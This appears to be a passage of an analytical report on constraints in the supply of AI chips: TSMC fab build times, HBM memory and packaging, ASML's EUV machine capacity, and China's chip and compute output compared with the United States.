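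If TSMC had started work before the announcement, Wei's rule still holds. Otherwise, the company expects to build a leading-edge fab in under 21 months, which is possible because Taiwanese fabs averaged 21 months in VerWey's data for the 2010s. TSMC has finished 20 chip and packaging plants in the Tainan science park, so it has experienced builders and suppliers nearby, and it has made 3-nanometre chips for years. On that schedule, Wei's two-year minimum would be too cautious for a place like Tainan, though probably not for a country where TSMC is starting afresh.

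In either case, the fab must still ramp up production. If that takes one to two years, it will reach full output between early 2029 and mid-2030. That is too late for a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027, but more than two years before Metaculus' median date for general AI.

### Memory and packaging

Memory is scarce too. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, according to Chiam and colleagues. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation the industry is adopting in 2026. The Rubin accelerator also has 50 percent more HBM than Blackwell, so supply has to grow by half just to equip the same number of processors.

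Memory makers, like TSMC, could take wafers from consumer products, but they would gain less from doing so. If sales of consumer devices fell by 25 percent, the ordinary memory left over would equal nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But a wafer holds only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM as of ordinary memory. Converting those wafers would therefore meet about 20 to 27 percent of HBM demand, even if the factories had all the extra equipment they needed.

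Memory makers also have less reason than before to convert ordinary memory production to HBM. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that it earns about as much as HBM under existing contracts, and sometimes more. To get more HBM, AI companies would probably have to offer higher prices in the negotiations for 2027. SemiAnalysis expects growing server demand to more than offset weak consumer sales for two years, so weak consumer sales would not ease the shortage before 2028.

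Memory also uses some of TSMC's scarcest wafers, leaving fewer for processors. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits on a base chip that connects it to the processor, and TSMC makes some of these base chips with its 3-nanometre process.

In March, Chiam and colleagues described capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging technology for AI chips, as tight but easing. TSMC had no reason to build packaging capacity for wafers it couldn't make, and customers could turn to other firms, such as ASE and Amkor. But on TSMC's July call, Wei told analysts that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. In October he said that capacity was still short, although TSMC was adding a lot every year, according to NOWnews.

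Both descriptions may have been right at the time. TSMC's 3-nanometre output rose quickly after March, so packaging could become the tighter limit even if packaging capacity did not fall.

Packaging is growing too. It brought in slightly over 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and in January the company expected a share in the low teens for 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of the earnings call. With total revenue now growing by 44 percent, a share of 12 to 14 percent would mean packaging revenue rises by roughly 65 to 90 percent. Higher prices account for an unknown part of this increase. TSMC is also spending 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

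### Why chipmakers fear building too much

Demand is strong enough that TSMC could order still more fabs, but Wei says it is cautious because customers' forecasts can't all come true. In July he said he believes that each customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If two AI companies each sincerely expected to win 60 percent of the same market and ordered chips for it, TSMC would be building for 120 percent of that market. In a shortage, customers may also order more than they need in the hope of getting enough.

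An idle fab is expensive because its owner has to pay for equipment and construction whether or not the machines run. In McKinsey Global Institute's model of a 28-nanometre plant, these make up 45 to 50 percent of the lifetime cost of a wafer. If the plant makes only half the wafers it was designed for, each one costs 45 to 50 percent more. Equipment and construction probably make up a larger share at the leading edge, where the machines cost more.

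TSMC therefore checks whether its customers will be able to use the chips. It looks at where they are building data centres and how far construction has got, and it has sent a team to the United States to inspect the sites and their power supply. Wei said in October that the results were encouraging. But in July he expected strong demand to last until about 2029 or 2030, and he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. The Tainan fab he announced in October will only just be reaching full output by that time.

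Suppliers run a similar risk. AsiaAI.FYI warns that chipmakers may order too many machines to protect themselves against the shortage, which would leave a glut if AI demand slowed. A forecast that nearly doubles in half a year could include some of these excess orders.

If TSMC invests $62 billion in 2026 and meets its latest fourth-quarter forecast, it will spend about 35 percent of the year's revenue on new capacity, a share similar to those of past years. Huang said in April that he expected revenue to grow faster than investment over the next several years. The expansion is large, but a company convinced that AI would soon do most office work would have reason to invest more.

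TSMC can also afford to wait before adding capacity. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 67.7 percent in the second quarter, so much of the harm from the shortage falls on its customers. The risk for TSMC is that those customers will switch to other chipmakers.

### What Samsung and Intel can add

Samsung's memory profits give it the money to expand. But Rißka writes that most of its fabs make memory chips and that it has been slow to add capacity for logic. Samsung's new American fab will start delivering chips in 2027. By Wei's rule for the ramp, it would reach full output in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, about when TSMC's new fabs do. Intel postponed much of its expansion and now has the American government's support.

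Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has already won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, though TSMC is working on them too, and that Nvidia will use Samsung's fabs for some data-centre products.

Wei doubts that switching manufacturers can relieve the shortage soon. He says a customer needs about five years in total to learn the new manufacturer's process, make test chips, and wait for new capacity and for production to ramp up. But Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, and his estimate includes the time to prepare new capacity. A customer that has already designed its chip for Samsung could get it made much sooner if Samsung has spare capacity.

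Intel can help fastest with packaging. Its EMIB technology joins processor and memory chips much as CoWoS does, and Google and Amazon are adopting it to differing degrees for their AI processors. A customer can have TSMC make the wafers and Intel package the chips, without moving the processor to a new manufacturing process. Wei said in July that he welcomed the alternative because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

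## ASML's lithography machines: the limit behind every new factory

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the makers of high-bandwidth memory all buy their EUV lithography machines from ASML, which sells none to China. Elsewhere, any company planning a leading-edge fab has to join the same queue for these machines, however fast it can put up the building.

### How an EUV machine prints a chip

Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, the research firm that estimated the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers. He describes how the machine works in *Dylan Patel*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in March 2026. The machine releases droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes the tin give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The most advanced of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre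 light, which can't draw such fine lines in one pass.

Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine guides it with mirrors instead of lenses. The light reflects off a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer, and lands on a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The machine scans one field of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, moving the mask and wafer in opposite directions, and repeats this dozens of times per wafer. A single logic chip can be no larger than one field, which is 858 square millimetres.

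A 3-nanometre wafer goes through lithography about 70 times, and about 20 of those passes need EUV. Between two EUV passes, other machines deposit and etch material and clean the wafer, often in dozens of steps. The new pattern must still land within about 3 nanometres of the earlier one.

### Why ASML can't simply build more

ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s, but according to Patel it needed another five to seven years to make the machines accurate and reliable enough for mass production. Nikon and Canon, which also make DUV machines, never brought an EUV machine to market. A newcomer would need the same years of development, as well as suppliers for parts that hardly anyone can make.

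Patel divides the machine into four main parts. The light source comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML owns, and the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut. The wafer stage and the optics come from Europe. A subsidiary of the German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML owns 24.9 percent of that subsidiary. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per machine, so 65 machines a year need fewer than 1,200 mirrors. At that volume the work is closer to a craft than to mass production, and a small error in a mirror's coating or curve can ruin the result. A supplier can't quickly train more of the highly specialised people who do this work.

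Delivery is slow too. ASML assembles the machine near Eindhoven, takes it apart and flies it to the customer on several planes. Engineers then put it back together and test it again, which takes many months.

Patel's second reason for the slow growth is that until recently nobody in the supply chain tried to grow much faster. Chip companies and their suppliers have been through many booms and busts, so when an AI company asks for a certain number of chips, each firm further up the chain plans for somewhat less. If that caution explains much of the limit, ASML's output could rise faster than its past growth suggests once the company and its suppliers believe the demand is real.

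### What ASML is shipping and planning

In its July results, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, over 50 percent more than it shipped in 2025. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027, for about 85 machines, and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110. Three months earlier, it had promised at least 60 machines in 2026 and capacity for at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

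By October, ASML expected even its larger plan to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, quoted in Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The company is looking for ways to increase supply further, especially from 2028, and on 8 September it began building a second large campus in Eindhoven. In July, management still aimed to meet demand without new cleanrooms, according to the summary in Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), so the campus will probably matter more for output after 2028 than before.

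In a July interview about its results, ASML (2026) said it had received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. In October, Fouquet said some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030 (transcript in *ASML Holding NV*, 2026). A company that placed its first order in July was therefore unlikely to get a machine before 2028, a wait of about a year and a half or more, followed by the months of reassembly and testing.

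For now, this wait fits within the two to three years that Wei allows for building a fab, because the company can order its machines when it decides to build. If the queue stretches to 2029 or 2030, a fab begun today could be finished before its machines arrive. The wait for machines would then determine B, the time to build a fab.

### Patel's estimate of 200 gigawatts

AI companies often measure their plans in gigawatts of electrical power drawn by their data centres. Patel estimates how many EUV machines are needed to supply one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. That much capacity requires about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of memory. At 20 EUV passes each, the 3-nanometre wafers take 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at roughly 2 million. If the 5-nanometre wafers also need about 20 passes each,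 memory accounts for nearly 0.8 million, or between four and five per wafer.

He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. In a year that makes

75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes.

Dividing 2 million by this gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to three and a half. Together they cost about $1.2 billion, and the gigawatt of data centre that depends on them costs about $50 billion.

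By Patel's count, chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. He expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027, and, even if it expands very aggressively, only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts at 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

The 3.5 machines have to work for a whole year to make the chips for one gigawatt, so the 200 gigawatts is yearly output, as Patel himself describes it. He compares it with the gigawatt a week that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that output. The total in operation would be larger than 200 gigawatts, since accelerators from earlier years would still be running.

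Two of the inputs need adjusting. The 700 machines include those that ASML will ship during 2030, which can't work for all of that year. Only 580 to 630 would be in place at the start of 2030, enough for 165 to 180 gigawatts. The second adjustment raises the total, because ASML plans to produce 110 machines in 2028, about two years before Patel expected such a number. If output then stays at 110 a year, chipmakers will have 730 to 780 machines at the end of 2030. That is only 4 to 11 percent more than Patel's 700, because the machines they already own make up so much of the total.

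The assumption of 75 wafers an hour matters far more. According to *ASML Holding NV*, the current machines can expose 230 wafers an hour. If every machine ran at that speed for 90 percent of the year, 1.1 of them would be enough for a gigawatt, and 700 could supply more than 600 gigawatts a year. No fab comes close to this, because older machines are slower and many layers need more light, and therefore more time, than the fixed dose assumed in ASML's rating. But Patel says he ignored throughput improvements for simplicity, so his figure is probably too low for 2030.

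### If only some of the machines serve AI

Reaching 200 gigawatts would also require using every EUV machine for AI, which Patel acknowledges is unrealistic. The machines also make ordinary memory and chips for phones and personal computers. The table shows yearly output in gigawatts for different shares of machine time, first with Patel's numbers and then with 750 machines and higher speeds. The speeds of 100 and 150 wafers an hour illustrate what the machines might average in use.

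| Share of machine time for AI | 700 machines, 75 wafers an hour | 750 machines, 100 wafers an hour | 750 machines, 150 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 50 | 70 | 105 |
| 50 percent | 100 | 145 | 215 |
| 75 percent | 150 | 215 | 320 |
| 100 percent | 200 | 285 | 430 |

By a rough estimate from Patel's figures, AI now uses around a quarter of the machines in place. He expects data centres in the United States to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, which would occupy 70 machines at 3.5 per gigawatt. The true share is somewhat higher, since other countries build data centres too, but AI could still take a good deal more.

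Patel is less hopeful about this, saying that no more capacity can be taken from phones and computers. That is nearly true of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, but EUV machines also print 5- and 2-nanometre chips and ordinary memory. Converting a working production line to another product is slow, but a chipmaker can put a new machine on whichever line earns most.

When that room is gone, AI chip production can grow only as fast as the total capacity of the lithography machines. Under ASML's current plan, the number of machines rises by about a quarter a year in 2027 and 2028. Higher throughput per machine adds to that, but capacity would still grow far more slowly than AI companies are used to. According to Patel, OpenAI's computing capacity more than tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 2 gigawatts.

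### Whether EUV becomes the limit in 2028–2030

Patel expects ASML to become the main constraint on AI compute in 2028 or 2029, after memory, wafers and fab buildings. ASML says it can't meet demand even in 2027, which suggests that lithography is already limiting chipmakers. But ASML measures demand by what chipmakers want to order, which in a shortage may be more than they need.

Money could also become the limit before the machines do. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion, while Patel puts 2026 spending across the whole supply chain at around $1 trillion. Even if AI gets only half of the machine time and the machines run at Patel's slow 75 wafers an hour, using that time would require about five times as much spending as in 2026. Plans on that scale exist. Besides Altman's 52 gigawatts a year, Patel mentions Elon Musk's goal of 100 gigawatts a year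 in space by 2028 or 2029, and he thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Together that comes to over 250 gigawatts a year. Whether anyone can pay for it depends on how much AI earns by then. The machines will very likely be the limit if AI is doing a large share of office work by 2030, but they may never be if AI improves slowly.

In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel objects that the industry has always found a way around the bottlenecks people have declared. When data centres couldn't get enough electricity from the grid, they installed gas turbines. Dylan Patel agrees that the industry overcame earlier limits, such as packaging and power, but argues that those were much simpler to expand, since a company can build a data centre in less than a year. The supply of new EUV machines is indeed harder to expand, but chipmakers have several ways to do more with the ones they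 can get.

**Higher throughput** is the quickest option. ASML sells upgrades for machines customers already own, and many are mostly software, so they take up little production time. In October the company reported €3.3 billion of quarterly revenue from service and upgrades, €400 million more than it had forecast. A new model due in 2027 will expose 260 wafers an hour, 13 percent more than today's, though ASML will ship only small numbers that year. MarketBeat reports that ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, too late to help much before 2030.

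**Using fewer EUV layers** would also help. Each EUV layer removed from the 3-nanometre chips saves 55,000 passes per gigawatt, or nearly 3 percent of the total, so removing five would save 14 percent. Engineers can replace an EUV pass with several DUV passes, but this adds steps and usually lowers the yield. ASML can also make only about 130 of the most advanced DUV machines in 2026, and it plans the same 30 percent increases for them. Meanwhile, the newest memory chips need more EUV passes than earlier generations.

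Newer EUV machines, called High NA, collect light over a wider angle and print finer patterns, so one pass can do the work of two or more on a standard machine. The 65 machines that ASML will ship this year do not include them. Intel already uses High NA machines in production. Samsung plans to start in 2028 and TSMC, which makes most AI processors, around 2030.

**Older processes** are the option Dwarkesh Patel presses hardest. Chipmakers could make AI processors at 7 nanometres, using only DUV if necessary, as Chinese companies do because they lack EUV machines. He points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are only about three times as fast as the A100, a 7-nanometre processor from 2020, when both do the same 16-bit arithmetic. Dylan Patel replies that arithmetic speed understates the difference. A large AI model runs on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside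 a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and roughly a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors fit more of the work inside one chip, where data moves fastest. He still thinks companies might turn to 7 nanometres if computing power becomes valuable enough. But these processors would also need memory, and he estimates that modern memory takes nearly two-fifths of the EUV passes.

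**Better chip design** may be the most important way around the EUV limit, and Patel's own example supports this. He says that when running two large Chinese models at a fixed speed, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform the previous generation, Hopper, by about 20 times, although both use the same manufacturing process. The gain comes mostly from how the chips connect and from the software. A similar improvement in future would let each pass through an EUV machine support far more AI work. It would not raise the limit in gigawatts, because gigawatts measure the electricity chips use, not how much computing they do with it.

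The limit is therefore much less fixed than the single figure of 200 gigawatts suggests. ASML's machines will probably hold back the growth of leading-edge output from 2027 until at least 2028. But faster machines and a larger share for AI could allow at least twice as many gigawatts a year as an even split at Patel's assumed speed, and better chip design can get more computing from each gigawatt.

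### What scarce machines mean for new fabs

If ASML has sold every EUV machine it can build, a new fab adds few or no leading-edge chips to the world's supply, because its machines would otherwise have gone to another fab. TSMC's second fab in Japan, for example, will need about six EUV machines to process 15,000 wafers a month, assuming 20 passes per wafer and Patel's throughput. That is 7 percent of what ASML plans to make in 2027. The fab will give Japan a source of leading-edge chips, but without it, those six machines might have gone to a fab in Taiwan.

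Subsidies for fabs in Arizona or Texas can likewise change where chips are made, which matters a great deal if a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan. To raise the world's total output, someone also has to pay for more mirrors, light sources and trained engineers years before the lithography machines reach a fab.

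## China's chip production without EUV machines

By VerWey's averages, China builds chip factories almost as quickly as Taiwan, but it can't buy the EUV machines that a leading-edge fab needs. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), SMIC, the partly state-owned company that makes China's most advanced chips, was due to receive its first EUV machine in 2019, but the Netherlands blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC has to use older DUV machines instead.

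### How SMIC prints fine patterns with DUV machines

When a layer's pattern is too fine to print in a single DUV pass, SMIC splits it into two or more coarser patterns and prints them one after another in the same place. SMIC used this technique, called multi-patterning, to reach 7 nanometres in 2022, which experts had not thought possible, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

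An invented example shows the cost. Suppose a lithography machine can make 1 million passes a year, and a chip has 20 fine layers. If each layer takes one pass, the machine can process 50,000 wafers. If each takes three, it can process only about 16,700. Every extra pass is also another chance for misalignment or dirt. If each one ruins 1 percent of the chips, the 40 extra passes leave 67 percent of them, and a yield of 80 percent falls to about 53.5 percent. With 65 large processors on a wafer, the machine's yearly output of working chips is

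one pass per layer: 50,000 × 65 × 0.80 = 2.6 million;

three passes per layer: 16,700 × 65 × 0.535 ≈ 580,000.

That is a loss of 78 percent. Real DUV machines expose more wafers an hour than EUV machines, so they recover some of it. But SMIC's chips are also less dense. Its best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, in its September 2026 report *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*

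Low yield hurts large chips most, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, yield falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a 70 percent yield. At the same density of defects, only 12 percent of AI processors measuring 800 square millimetres would work. By the same rule, the yield would be about 18 percent at 665 square millimetres and 35 percent at 400. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has reduced the size of its pieces by roughly this much. Its 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 combines two of about 400.

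SMIC is also slower. JP Morgan analysts estimate that a chip takes about six months from the start of the wafer and another two for packaging, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

### Huawei's processors and CXMT's memory

Huawei's Ascend 950 is rated at about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. It is also less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the weaker successor could be a sign that Chinese fabs are struggling to make such processors in quantity. He suspects that TSMC made most or even all of the earlier Ascend chips. TSMC did make about 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company in breach of American export controls. They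 were enough for chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

SMIC now has more wafers for Huawei than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below as 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to get millions of processor dies (separate pieces of silicon).

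High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcer part. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce it in volume, and its product is about two generations behind the best. CXMT can't buy EUV machines either. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these estimates.

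Until now, Huawei has relied mostly on foreign memory. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. Huawei has designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage. One version, the 950PR, probably uses slower ordinary memory and handles the first stage of running a model, processing the user's request. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but moves less data. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to producing the answer.

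### China's output in 2026

Because the chips differ so much in computing power, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range.

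McGuire estimates numbers of chips, which the table converts to H100 equivalents at 0.77 per 910C and 0.5 per 950. Figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, appear in a Hudson Institute article and are in Nvidia B300s, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100 equivalents | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Under 4 percent of Nvidia |
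| McGuire, median case | 1 million | About 640,000 | About 2 percent of Nvidia |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | About 1.3 million | About 4 percent of Nvidia |
| Institute for Progress | | 155,000–400,000 | 1–2 percent of the United States |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest, but Huawei is far behind on all of them. For another comparison, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

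Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also design AI processors. Epoch assumes Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power Chinese designers produce, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

Not all of the 1.5 million Huawei chips in Epoch's total are entirely Chinese-made. The total includes 430,000 of the older 910C, which use foreign memory, and 80,000 of the 950DT with smuggled HBM. These two groups make up about two-fifths of the computing power. Only 240,000 chips have Chinese HBM. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, whose slower memory could come from CXMT.

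Past estimates have also been too low. In June 2025 the American government expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire's deliberately aggressive case was 800,000, which is what Epoch now thinks Huawei produced. Much of the unexpected output relied on foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled, so it is weak evidence of how fast Chinese fabs can grow. Still, these underestimates are a reason to doubt the low end of the table.

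H100 equivalents probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because they leave out software and the connections between chips. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire, compared with 77 percent based on its specifications. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't get a training run to finish. Huawei tries to make up for weaker processors by linking more of them. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But distant chips in these systems share connections that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the systems work.

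### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC could make denser chips if a Chinese company supplied EUV machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's best-known lithography company, has mainly sold machines for older processes. SiCarrier, a state-backed toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, develops other kinds of chipmaking equipment. Neither company is known to sell an EUV machine.

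Huawei is allegedly working on two ways to produce EUV light, according to CSIS. The first is ASML's method of firing lasers at droplets of tin. Huawei was reportedly testing a prototype and aimed to use it to make 5-nanometre chips in 2026 and reach volume production in 2027. The second would use an electron beam to produce continuous light instead of pulses, which might be more efficient but requires several breakthroughs.

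Those dates now look much too early. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2027 processor to use SMIC's N+3 process and the 2028 one to use N+4, which is about 20 percent denser. Both processes use DUV machines. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

ASML's history suggests a similar date. If Huawei's prototype worked in 2025 and its engineers took the same five to seven years as ASML to prepare it for mass production, the machines would be ready between 2030 and 2032. If a fab was ready when the machines arrived, Wei's one to two years of ramp-up would bring China's first EUV fab to full output between 2031 and 2034. China could be faster than ASML because it knows the method works and can hire people with experience, or slower because Huawei would have to find or create its own suppliers of mirrors and lasers, which ASML could buy from specialised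 firms abroad.

### How many AI chips China already has

Barath Harithas of CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, about a third as many. He used SemiAnalysis data to add up installed chips and projected deliveries. For China, he counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia had modified to meet the first American export rules, 1.9 million of the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China after the rules tightened, and 1.9 million Ascends. He left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

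The Chinese projection was probably too high. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria later counted only about 3 million chips in the same categories. His count is lower partly because Washington stopped sales of the H20, the most common of the weaker chips, in April 2025.

Counting chips also makes the gap look smaller than it is. An H20 does only 15 percent as much arithmetic as an H100, so Zakaria's 3 million chips are equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, though the H20 has fast memory and is much better at running models than this comparison suggests. Newer estimates measure computing power instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips, a ratio of about seven to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing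 the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

Zakaria's full count includes every source and comes to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of China's AI compute | H100 equivalents | Share | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16 percent | 395,000–570,000 |
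| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16 percent | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 32 percent | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36 percent | 600,000–1,800,000 |

About two-thirds of the computing power available to China therefore comes from foreign chips. The true dependence is greater. Huawei's processors account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents in the third row, and McGuire considers it possible that TSMC made all of their logic dies. In that case, chips without a known foreign die make up only about 7 percent of the total.

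The smuggling figure is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, by combining two methods. One starts with known allegations of diverted chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and assumes that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, though it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch's combined figure is higher than Zakaria's mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer, more powerful models.

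Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to distant data centres, but the delay between China and Malaysia matters little if all the processors in a training run are in Malaysia. Rented chips should therefore count fully, although the US government could cut off many of them by attaching conditions to chip exports.

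Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also for ChinaTalk, reached almost the same total of 2.8 million by instead estimating how much computing power China's AI models need. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because Corvino's total depends heavily on his assumption that 20 percent of China's chips are running at any moment. Changing that figure by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100 equivalents.

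A change in trade policy could add more to China's computing power than years of factory building. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 and has faster memory. McGuire calculates that buying 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also exceed Zakaria's entire count, which left out the H200 because the orders were still unconfirmed.

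For training a single leading model, China's total chip supply matters less than how many chips one company can bring together. CSIS argued that China could match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and keep pace as they grew, but not once a model needed millions. The gap has since widened. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds Ascend chips with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, more than Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

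### Whether China can catch up within a decade

One argument for China is that it is adding capacity quickly. SemiAnalysis projects that SMIC's advanced capacity will rise by nearly 80 percent in two years and that CXMT's HBM wafers will increase twentyfold in three. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and export controls don't cover all of them. There is plenty of demand to pay for this expansion. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, someone who appears to have co-written *AI 2027* sees "a very serious chance" that China will overtake the United States in computing power after 2030. The commenter argues that by then China might have EUV and American data centres may be short of electricity.

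Huawei also has a plan that doesn't depend on EUV. It wants to stack two or more layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it aims to fit as many transistors into each square millimetre of chip area, counting all layers, as a 1.4-nanometre process would. Its first phone chip of this kind, in 2026, is 54 percent denser than its previous phone chip. China has experienced packaging companies, and it can still import most of the machines that bond the layers.

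AI processors are harder to stack because they are bigger and run much hotter. If 12 percent of large dies work, only about 1 percent of two-die stacks will work, unless the manufacturer can test the dies first and bond only the good ones. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030, two years after Epoch expects Nvidia to stack layers of better transistors made with a 1.6-nanometre process.

Epoch therefore concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's yearly output would rise to about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's. In 2026 the gap comes mostly from memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 CXMT's expansion reduces Nvidia's memory lead to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips get 9 times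 as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output is still about 100 times Huawei's. More memory factories help Huawei less and less if SMIC can't also make better processors.

Halving the gap every two years would bring Huawei level with Nvidia around 2041. Epoch also considers a much more optimistic case, in which China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and devotes 30 percent of them to HBM. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year. If Nvidia's output kept growing slightly more than fourfold every two years, as Epoch projects from 2026 to 2028, Nvidia would make about 430 million, or 24 to 36 times as much. If the gap kept narrowing at the faster rate implied by this case, Huawei would catch up sometime from 2034 to 2037.

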